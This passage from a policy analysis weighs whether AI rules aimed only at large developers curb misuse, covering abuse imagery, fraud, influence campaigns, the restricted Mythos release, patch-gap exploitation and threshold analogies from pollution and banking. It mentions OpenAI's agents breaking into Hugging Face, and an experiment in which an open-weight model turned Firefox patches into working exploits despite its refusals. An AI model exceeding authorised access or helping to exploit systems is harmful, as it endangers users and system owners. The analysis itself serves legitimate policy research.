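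Laws aimed at the tools fit this harm better than laws aimed at large developers. A British bill close to becoming law in March 2026 would make it a crime to make, possess or supply a model designed to generate child abuse images, whoever built it. American law has no such offence, and one district court has suggested that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated images. Hosting sites can also block these models. Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material, and they found no models there that produced photorealistic images of minors. Some models made for abuse material end up in the dark-web forum's collection instead.

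### Fraud and influence campaigns

There is very little evidence about which models fraudsters use. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots that criminals were selling under the name WormGPT. One ran on Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Two products are too few to estimate market share, but they suggest that the sellers didn't care whether a model was open-weight. Buyers want convincing messages in good English, and a model that fits on a home computer can now write them.

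Fraud is also difficult for a closed provider to stop. A request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks the same from a fraudster as from an accountant. The provider has to rely on other signs, such as one account asking for hundreds of slightly different versions. A fraudster can avoid producing these signs by spreading the work over several accounts.

The evidence on influence campaigns is better, though nearly all of it comes from closed providers. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. They also ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know who they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough to draw official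 denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

Much of the effect came from work that ChatGPT did not do. A couple of hired writers could have produced the nearly 100 articles attributed to seven invented journalists. The front organisation and the outlets willing to publish were harder to replace. Losing access to ChatGPT would therefore have made these campaigns somewhat slower and more expensive, but probably would not have stopped them.

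Convenience is probably part of the reason they used a service that could detect and ban them instead of downloading a model. Developers in SlashData's survey complained much more about deploying and maintaining open models than about the models' performance, and a propaganda office running one would have to do the same work. Quality in less common languages may also matter.

The mild penalty for being caught seems at least as important. A propagandist working for their own government who is caught loses an account and opens another, while someone who makes child abuse images risks prison. This difference helps explain why the forums forbid hosted models and propagandists don't seem to mind them. If closed providers became much better at detecting misuse, propagandists would have a reason to switch to open-weight models, and Vercel notes that changing models on its service takes one line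 of code.

OpenAI's reports may also exaggerate how many operators choose closed services, because the company can describe only the campaigns that used its own models. A careful group that switched to a downloaded model two years ago would not appear in the reports.

### Why misuse of downloaded models is hard to see

The provider of a closed model can use payment details and connection records to link one suspicious account to others, then publish what it finds. Others learn that a downloaded model has been misused only when a victim complains, the police seize a computer or a researcher finds the results online.

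Providers' reports overstate the role of closed models in misuse, while evidence from dark-web forums overstates the role of open ones. Comparing the two sources won't reliably show what share of misuse involves each type of model, because the reports mostly cover propaganda and hacking and the forum evidence covers child abuse.

Misuse of a closed model can go undetected. Outsiders could count Grok's images because X displayed them publicly. If users had made them in a private app, only xAI could have counted them, and outsiders would have learned the number only if xAI chose to publish it. Hosts of open-weight models could similarly monitor what their customers do, but some promise not to store any data, and the main frontier laws do not require them to monitor.

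The Internet Watch Foundation says that hidden data in an image file can sometimes reveal which model, software and add-ons produced it, but offenders can strip this data out. Many of the models and images also sit on offline machines or pass through encrypted networks, where the charity cannot see them. Scam emails usually carry no hidden data showing which model produced them.

Police forces could produce better figures with little extra work by recording which models they find on seized computers. The sample would not be representative, since careless offenders are easier to catch, but it would include people who used closed services as well as those who downloaded a model. For fraud, investigators could ask convicted offenders which models they used and search the records of scam operations they shut down.

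### What a rule on large developers could reach

The table applies the earlier formula for additive harms to a law that requires large developers to take strong precautions against each kind of misuse. The ranges are rough judgements because there is too little evidence to measure how much a rule could prevent. The figures for the part the rule stops count only what the law would add to companies' existing precautions. In the last column, the lower end combines all the pessimistic values and the upper end combines all the optimistic ones.

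| Harm | Share through covered developers | Part the rule stops | Part that reappears elsewhere | Total harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of adults | 20–70% | 50–90% | 20–60% | 4–50% |
| Child abuse material | 5–30% | 50–80% | 50–90% | 0.3–12% |
| Fraud | 30–70% | 10–30% | 60–95% | 0.2–8% |
| Influence campaigns | 30–80% | 10–40% | 50–90% | 0.3–16% |

The estimate for sexual images of adults has the widest range, because nobody knows how many images each downloaded model produces. A rule on the largest developers is most likely to work against these images, because many of the people who make them are casual users, and a large service can recognise a request to undress someone far more easily than a fraudulent invoice. The earlier judgement that such a rule would do little against abusive images was therefore probably too pessimistic about images of adults, at least while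 popular services differ so much in what they refuse.

Even a small percentage reduction in child abuse material is worthwhile, and large services have no good reason to permit any of it. But the most committed offenders already avoid those services. Better checks at banks and telephone companies would probably reduce fraud more than tougher duties on model developers, because those checks work regardless of which model wrote the message.

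California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois would achieve almost none of this because they concern catastrophic risks. To prevent another episode like Grok's, a legislature would have to name the harm in the law, and would probably do better to base the threshold on a service's number of users than on training compute. Grok's images spread because X gave millions of people an editing tool, and a model trained with a hundredth of the compute could have made them.

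## Whether defenders use the time before capabilities spread

Rules on the largest developers can do little to prevent fraud or child abuse imagery, but they may still be worth having if early warning and restricted access give everyone else time to prepare for new dangers. This is probably the strongest argument for covering only large developers when capabilities spread, but it works only if people use the time. Hacking is the best test case, since a developer restricted a model in April 2026 to give others time to prepare for it.

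### The case for adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made the argument in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a response to proposals to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. She accepts that terrorists might misuse AI catastrophically, but thinks the proposals' proponents confuse two targets. One is the frontier, where training costs keep rising and few companies can compete. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which becomes cheaper every year after someone first achieves it, so keeping it from terrorists requires ever more intrusive controls.

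Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that nuclear non-proliferation was extremely costly but somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

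Toner would instead treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen this period with better forecasts of what models will be able to do, which start it earlier, and modest delays to open releases, which end it later. The defences need not involve AI. Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery after a large attack, and stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had earlier urged governments to pay more attention to such measures, alongside efforts to change what the models can do.

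In the earlier calculation, the buffer is the lag L. If defenders need D months to prepare, the public is exposed for D − L months. Toner concedes that L may be too short or D too long. A new technique could also suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She doesn't apply the argument to loss of control, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

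### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations early use of the model to secure important software. The public got no access. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic argued in the announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

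The head start lasted about five months. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months, which suggests that it had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview when it came out, so some of the advantage may have lasted longer.

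It is also unclear how much attackers lost by waiting. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. The security company Aisle claimed its own agents did better in several tests. If skilled attackers had equivalent tools in April, the restriction mainly held back less skilled ones.

The restriction also held back defenders outside the programme. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, objects that the restriction denied these defenders the most advanced model just as attackers gained access to nearly equivalent open-weight ones. Hugging Face had a related problem in July while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to an account Willison quotes, its staff first tried closed models through commercial services. The work involved sending large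 amounts of real attack code, and the services' safeguards blocked it because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff finished the investigation with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

This objection is weaker for organisations that only use software. A hospital rarely searches its suppliers' code for flaws, so it can benefit from Glasswing without access to the model, as long as the suppliers send it patches. The objection is stronger for people who write software or investigate attacks. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access. Security teams can now apply for the tier that suits their work, but GLM-5.3 had already been available for over a month when Anthropic made this change.

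### Counting the repairs

By 2 November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic had entered 7,349 of them in a public ledger. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reviewed the ledger a week later. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 1,654 entries were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn 419 others. Of the rest, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. It had not yet reported the remaining 193.

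VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a "staggering failure" and notes that the number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since early September. But the figure of 217 includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German technology site, points out that Anthropic's own dashboard shows 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix.

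The wider count also changes the trend. It was 97 on 22 May (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*) and 421 in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers therefore repaired about 208 flaws in the following eight weeks rather than 15.

Even 208 repairs is a small number compared with the number of reports. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by 2 November, and 4,458 of them still had no fix (Anthropic, 2026). At 26 repairs a week, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the rest. This estimate is somewhat unfair, because many of the reports were only weeks old and some will turn out to be mistaken or unimportant. But it suggests that a longer head start would not have helped much by itself, since one more month at that pace would have produced about 110 repairs.

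Both counts also leave out what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. KIberblick notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws without these appearing in Anthropic's figures. SecurityPal (2026), a vendor's blog, says that Palo Alto Networks shipped five times its usual number of patches and that Oracle reported fixing flaws several times faster. These are companies' accounts of their own success, though a business with paid engineers would plausibly repair its code faster than a volunteer. However, neither count shows whether anyone has installed the fixes.

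The main constraint on open-source repairs is human labour. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers this way. As many as 4,100 confirmed flaws, some of them duplicates, may therefore have gone unreported. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, some of them because the maintainers had asked for every finding.

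Direct reports save Anthropic's checkers time but can take up a lot of maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Poireault writes that of the 34 he had assessed or published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Nine still awaited a decision, according to VulnCheck. Claude also seems to overrate how serious flaws are. Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. A maintainer who can't trust the ratings has to read every report, which delays urgent repairs.

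A law that requires a large developer to give defenders early access could therefore also require it to pay for checking and fixing the flaws that are found. Otherwise, volunteers do most of that work while the developer gets credit for finding the flaws.

### More flaws on record, and more attacks

Glasswing accounts for a small part of the increase in known flaws. VulnCheck counted 93,450 flaws published in 2026 up to 9 November and credited Anthropic with 442 of them, about 0.5%.

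A newly recorded flaw is often good news, because it was already in the software and somebody can now repair it. In October, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, the latest in a run of monthly records that *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) links to faster discovery by AI. This suggests that a large company can repair far more flaws in its own software when they are found faster.

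According to VulnCheck, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, and it knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, Microsoft, 2026) also finds that attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset. The total number of recorded flaws therefore greatly exaggerates how many defenders need to fix urgently.

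However, even if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, defenders face more exploited flaws as the total grows. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 flaws out of 50,000, but 1,400 out of 100,000. The share could also still rise, because many of this year's flaws are so recent that attackers have had little time to use them.

### When a repair reveals the flaw

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because anyone who compares the new code with the old can work out what was wrong. Users are exposed until they receive the update, a period security researchers call the patch gap. Exploiting this gap used to take considerable skill. In June, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reported that Mythos had turned eight of 18 Firefox security patches into working attacks, but few people could use Mythos.

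By October an open-weight model could do similar work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six recent Firefox versions came out, and up to 48 hours per version. It produced a working attack on all six for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. In the researchers' offline tests, a user could lose private files just by visiting a web page.

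The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the project's cost. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and did not break into it. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate, previously unknown flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed in its 27 October release. The experiment shows that repeating the attack on a new version is cheap once someone has done the preparation, and that the model's refusals did not hinder the work, but it doesn't show that anyone with $1,000 can attack any browser.

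Firefox is also better protected than most software. Anthropic chose it for its tests because it updates automatically and is close to the best case for defenders. Among the patches Anthropic studied, the median gap between a published fix and the release containing it was 19 days. If an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for the other 17. Firefox and Chrome have since moved to roughly weekly updates. If every fix went out in the next update, the longest exposure would be about five days plus the time users take to restart the browser.

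It is less clear how often criminals move this fast. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) analysed 1,656 flaws in a US government catalogue and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation, with only 23% confirmed as exploited within a week. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the government may confirm an attack long after it began and its catalogue covers many older flaws. Rapid7's figure is probably the better guide to new flaws, though Heaton's analysis is a reminder that attackers also succeed with old ones that nobody has patched.

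A head start is therefore most useful for finding and repairing old flaws before attackers can find them. It helps much less with flaws that developers repair after it ends, because attackers will then have a capable model too. Defenders need a permanently shorter patch gap for those flaws. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster.

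### Which defences fit into the time available

AISI estimates that the lag in hacking is four to seven months, which is long enough for many ordinary repairs. Poireault reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found organisations left known flaws open for a median of 87 days when attackers were known to exploit them and 107 days otherwise. These data are from February 2026, before the surge in AI-discovered flaws, so the times may have changed.

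These figures count from the day a flaw becomes public, but when AI discovers a new flaw, someone must first write a fix. Suppose that takes the maintainer 90 days, and organisations then take the median 107 days to install it. Half of them are still unprotected after 197 days, or about six and a half months. If the lag before capabilities spread is seven months, half the organisations will have installed the fix with about two weeks to spare. If the lag is four months, about half will remain exposed for at least another two and a half months after it ends. Even with a seven-month lag, the slowest organisations are exposed for much longer, and attackers can look for them.

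The table compares several defences with the lag. The entries given only as "weeks" or "years" are rough judgements.

| Defence | Time needed | Fits within four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a browser | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Installing an available patch | Median of 87 to 107 days | For more than half of the flaws |
| Monitoring networks for intruders | Weeks to months | Yes, where there are staff to do it |
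| Repairing the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported | Over three years at the autumn's pace | No |
| Replacing vulnerable hospital and industrial systems | Years | No |
| Introducing new cryptography | Years | No |
| Building vaccine capacity | Years | No |

Patching is slow partly because an update can break something. According to Axios, security teams often have to test patches first, and many fixes require downtime, which is hard to arrange for a machine that keeps a patient alive. An expert quoted in SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* expects cheap hacking models to do the most damage to industrial controls, cameras and building systems, because owners often don't know what equipment they have and seldom patch it. According to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Anthropic expects securing critical infrastructure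 to take years.

Replacing cryptography takes even longer. The American standards agency, NIST, asked for designs that could resist quantum computers in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. Every product that uses the old methods then has to change. If a model discovered a serious weakness in a common encryption method, D would be many years, and a lag of seven months would barely reduce it.

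Defences against biological attack are similarly slow, and the time to build some of them may already have run out. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had begun for models able to help novices make known pathogens. By the estimate given earlier, a model that fits on a home graphics card had roughly matched Google's best model of March 2025 within eleven months. Factories that can quickly make vaccines against an unfamiliar virus take longer than that to plan, build and license. A government could, however, buy a stockpile of masks within months.

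A defence that takes years to build can still be worth starting even if the buffer lasts only months. It will not be ready for the first models that spread, but it may be ready for later, more capable ones. A government can also replace hospital computers it already knows are insecure without waiting for a model like Mythos.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Open-weight developers can also give defenders a head start by announcing a model before publishing its weights. In August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's hacking scores but held back the weights for a two-week evaluation (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws and presented the release as a "shield" for defenders.

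Two weeks is enough to warn people and repair a few urgent flaws, but it is less than a fifth of the median time that Moody's found organisations took to patch flaws already under attack. Anyone could already download GLM-5.3 when CAISI published its assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September. A smaller and cheaper version, GLM-5.3-flash, had followed at the end of August. The programmer jyn (2026) estimates in the blog post *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that running this version at home requires hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000.

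The delay was voluntary, and Z.ai could use it to present itself as responsible while giving up little. During a longer wait, a rival could have released a better open-weight model. An open-weight developer therefore has good reason to keep the delay short unless its competitors must wait too. The American state laws don't require any developer to wait, and their compute threshold probably excludes Z.ai. A waiting period that applied only to releasing weights would need the Chinese government's cooperation and a much lower threshold, perhaps one based on hacking scores like those Z.ai published.

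## Size thresholds in pollution, banking and online platforms

Frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured how much harm they displace, but governments have exempted small factories, banks and websites from other rules for decades. In natural experiments, researchers can compare similar places or companies that happened to fall on different sides of a threshold. The results help estimate quantities in the earlier formula for additive harms, especially the share of harm that covered actors cause (s) and the fraction of prevented harm that reappears elsewhere (d).

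### A threshold that captures most emissions

The American system for reporting greenhouse gases covers most emissions while exempting most businesses. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009) generally requires a site to report if its emissions in a year would cause more warming than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The EPA estimated that its 25,000-tonne threshold for greenhouse gas reporting would cover about 10,000 facilities and 85% of the country's emissions. The agency also considered thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes, according to Industrial Info Resources' *EPA Wades Through Comments on Its Draft Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule*. It found that a 10,000-tonne threshold would cost small businesses more.

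That estimate has held up well. *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026), by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, reports that the programme captures 85% to 90% of American emissions from just over 8,000 facilities. Ten parent companies produce 23.3% of the direct emissions.

Coverage is high partly because the rule also applies to fossil fuel suppliers, which report the emissions their customers will produce. For example, a petrol supplier's report covers emissions from drivers, who don't file reports themselves. An AI law gains coverage in a similar way when it places duties on a developer whose model runs inside thousands of other companies' products. The law loses much of this advantage once the model's weights are public, because others can then use the model without going through the developer.

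The 2009 rule requires sites to measure and report their emissions but not to cut them, so despite its high coverage, it directly prevents none of the harm (e = 0). Any benefit comes from what governments, investors and the public do with the data. American AI laws that rely on disclosure have the same limitation.

The data also depend on how companies measure. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that an industry consultant expected a revised calculation method to raise some oil and gas companies' reported methane four- to tenfold. Another consultant predicted an increase of only about 16%. If the higher estimate is right for many companies, the programme has been missing a lot of methane at sites it already covers. An AI developer that assesses its own catastrophic risks has at least as much freedom to choose a method that makes them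 look smaller.

The programme's future is uncertain. In September 2025 the agency proposed to end reporting for 46 of its 47 source categories, and it later moved the deadline for 2025 reports to 30 October 2026, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The proposal was still pending in August. Meanwhile, states are expanding their own requirements, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*.

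Many oil and gas companies asked the government to keep the programme, but Santarsiero found that the industry was also lobbying privately to weaken the methane rules. Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication at George Mason University, told her that oil executives will always prefer weak rules they already meet to no rules. Large AI developers' support for a disclosure law is similarly poor evidence that the law is strict.

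### Fewer large plants, and more small ones

US smog rules show how industry responds when regulators watch the largest plants most closely. Since 1978 the government has classified every county by whether its air meets national standards. A new plant in a county that fails must install the cleanest equipment in existence, whatever the cost. In a county that passes, equipment requirements originally applied only to plants able to emit more than about 100 tons of a pollutant a year, and officials could consider cost.

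Enforcement favoured small plants even more than the rules did. State inspectors had few resources and started with the biggest polluters. They sometimes didn't know a smaller plant existed, and even in the 1990s they visited many small plants once or twice a decade or not at all.

Becker and Henderson's *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* compares how many new plants opened from 1963 to 1992 in American counties under strict and lighter rules, allowing for permanent differences between counties. The strict rules reduced openings by 26% to 45%, depending on the industry. In their 1997 working paper, *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*, the drop was largest in industrial organic chemicals, where plants are biggest. They found no effect in a related industry that emitted much less of the pollution behind smog, which makes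 it less likely that the drop was a coincidence.

Companies with several plants also began avoiding strict counties about five years earlier than single-plant firms, whose plants were typically about a tenth the size. In the metal container industry, companies with several plants opened 106 plants between 1967 and 1972 but only 45 between 1987 and 1992. Single-plant firms opened almost the same number in both periods (71 and then 72), so their share of new plants rose from 40% to 62%.

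A growing share for uncovered actors can therefore be a misleading measure of displacement, because the small firms may not have grown while the large ones withdrew. Becker and Henderson also warn that the national trend is weaker evidence than their comparison between counties, because they have to infer the trend's cause from its timing.

Small chemical firms opened 176 plants between 1977 and 1982, up from 111 a decade earlier, but most of them failed. Of the 55 that opened in counties with lighter rules, only ten were still operating in 1987, compared with 50 of the 121 in counties with strict rules. By 1992 small firms' share of all chemical plants had hardly changed. The rules did not make it easier for small firms to build factories or find customers, and they had to do both to take over the large companies' business.

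The published paper nevertheless concludes that both the shift to small new plants and "grandfathering", the practice of exempting equipment already in use, harmed the environment. Exempt plants had an advantage over new competitors, so they stayed open longer. An open-weight model published before an AI law takes effect has a similar advantage and, unlike a plant, does not wear out.

Becker and Henderson (2001), in *Costs of Air Quality Regulation*, found that heavily regulated new plants started out much larger than others but then invested less, partly because every expansion needed another expensive permit. An AI law that requires a new report for every substantial modification could likewise encourage developers to make fewer, larger changes, which might be harder to test.

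Displacing smog isn't always harmful, because a plant that moves from a polluted city to a cleaner rural county has fewer neighbours to hurt. But a fraudster who moves from a closed AI model to an open-weight one can still reach the same victims.

### Emissions that moved to other states

California's carbon market, introduced in 2013, requires factories and power stations that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year to have an allowance for each tonne. They get some allowances free and buy the rest. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) used the federal reporting data to follow 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at affected plants with the change at similar unaffected plants.

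The result depended on how easily a company could raise money. Companies with limited access to outside finance cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to plants elsewhere. But their plants in other states emitted 29% more relative to plants owned by companies with no Californian operations. Companies with easy access to finance did not measurably change their emissions in either place.

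The two percentages don't cancel out, because they have different baselines and a company may have much more capacity outside California than inside it. The effect on the climate depends on the company's total emissions, which rose by as much as 21% among the financially constrained companies. In this measured case, d appears to exceed one, meaning that the rule increased emissions at the companies that responded to it.

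It is somewhat surprising that moving production would raise a company's total emissions so much. If a company emits 20 tonnes in California and 80 elsewhere, cutting its California emissions by a third saves about 7 tonnes, while a 29% rise elsewhere adds about 23. Moving the same production to dirtier plants could explain some of the difference, but these companies may also have had other reasons to expand. Bartram and colleagues tried to rule these out by measuring financial constraints at least three years before the market opened and allowing for trends in each industry.

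The study also found that companies mostly moved production, and the emissions that came with it, to plants that did the same job and had spare capacity, especially in nearby or less regulated states. One oil company cut emissions at a large Californian refinery by 8% over three years and raised them by more than 10% at some of its largest refineries elsewhere, including in Louisiana and Texas. A company without spare capacity elsewhere would have had to build it before moving production.

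The emissions in this study moved across a border, not to smaller plants, so the study is better evidence about rules that apply in only one jurisdiction than about size thresholds. The closest parallel in AI is a large developer moving risky work to a foreign subsidiary, or a foreign rival taking over that work.

Electricity is even easier to replace from outside, because a customer can't tell which power station supplied it. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2009) simulated a carbon rule for California's electricity that exempted producers in other states. The partial rule achieved only about a third of the emissions reduction of a complete rule, at more than twice the cost per tonne. These figures are simulated rather than observed, but later evidence agrees on the direction of the effect.

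Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2012), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, found that foreign competitors outside a carbon rule would offset some of the domestic reductions, but that a rule designed to limit this leakage could still leave society better off. The usual example is a charge on imports, which works for cement and steel because they have to pass through customs. Downloaded AI models don't, so a similar charge would be hard to enforce on them.

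### The bank that failed below the line

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter standards on American banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, which freed about two dozen groups from automatic coverage. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to groups between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 it chose fairly light ones.

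Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank, about half its size, failed two days later.

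The government then used an emergency power reserved for "systemic risk" to protect every depositor at both banks. Legislators had treated banks of this size as too small to endanger the financial system, but the government decided within a weekend that they could. When fear can spread between institutions, the failure of one that the rules don't cover can do damage far beyond its own customers.

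People still dispute how much the 2018 law contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, the Fed's head of supervision, put most of the blame on the bank's managers. It also criticised supervisors for acting too slowly on problems they had found. But it concluded that the lighter standards, together with a less assertive style of supervision after 2018, had made it harder to supervise the bank effectively.

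The review calculated that the earlier rules would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could quickly turn into cash. The bank would have been about 9% short of the requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Randal Quarles, who held Barr's job when the Federal Reserve relaxed the standards, denied that the changes had caused the failure. Other defenders of the 2018 law pointed out that the official stress tests at the time mostly used scenarios with falling interest rates, so an extra test might well have missed the problem.

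The older rules probably wouldn't have stopped a run in which customers withdrew a quarter of deposits in a day. They would have given supervisors an earlier reason to intervene, but supervisors had been slow to act on the reasons they already had. The higher threshold therefore seems to have made the failure somewhat more likely without being its main cause.

The bank's growth also shows a weakness of thresholds based on past figures. The bank roughly tripled in size in two years, but it faced tougher duties only after its average assets had stayed above a threshold for several quarters. AI companies such as Z.ai can grow even faster, so a test based on last year's revenue or spending could miss a company while its models are spreading most quickly.

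### Lending that moved to other companies

Rules on banks can also send their business to lenders that the rules don't cover. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) found that shadow banks' share of new American mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Shadow banks here are companies that make loans but don't take deposits, so they escape much of the regulation that applies to banks.

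One study examined four increases in the regulatory burden on traditional banks, including higher capital requirements and a change of supervisor. Traditional banks lent less in places that depended more on the affected banks, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. A model fitted to the data attributes about 60% of the shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to better technology.

This 60% describes why shadow banks grew, whereas d would measure how much of the banks' lost lending, and of the risk that came with it, reappeared. The risk also changed form, because a shadow bank's failure doesn't endanger insured deposits. Still, the study is good evidence that a category of less regulated companies can expand within a few years when customers barely notice the difference between suppliers.

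The government kept some influence over these lenders because most of them quickly sold their loans, often to buyers with government backing. Those buyers could set standards for the mortgages they bought, regardless of who had made them. Companies that host open-weight models could enforce standards in a similar way, but people who have downloaded a model depend on hosts far less than mortgage lenders depend on buyers.

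### Banned communities on smaller websites

The European Union's Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess the risks they create for society, take steps to reduce them and pay for independent audits. Smaller services have lighter duties, such as acting on reports of illegal content. The European Commission named the first 19 large services in April 2023, and in December 2025 it fined one of them, X, €120 million.

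Telegram, a messaging service that extremists and criminals have used heavily, reported about 41 million monthly users in the EU in February 2024, just below the threshold. Nobody has measured what share of online harm the services above the threshold account for, but a service just below it can evidently matter a great deal.

The best evidence on displacement comes from voluntary bans by platforms. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed several forums devoted to abuse. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared members of two of these forums with similar users elsewhere on the site. More members than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed on Reddit cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

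Other communities left to set up their own websites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two of them, a forum of Donald Trump's supporters and one for "incels", men who resent women over their own lack of sexual success. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. The Trump supporters who moved also showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation, while the incels mostly did not.

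*Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues, 2021) found a similar trade-off among users of Gab, a site with few rules, who had been suspended from Twitter or Reddit. After their suspension, they posted more on Gab, and more abusively, but could reach fewer people.

In such results, d is the share of people who move multiplied by the ratio of the harm each does afterward to the harm each did before. If 40% of a community follows it to a new site and each person then does 1.5 times as much harm, d is 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6, and the ban prevents 40% of the harm. If 80% follow, d is 1.2 and the ban increases the total harm.

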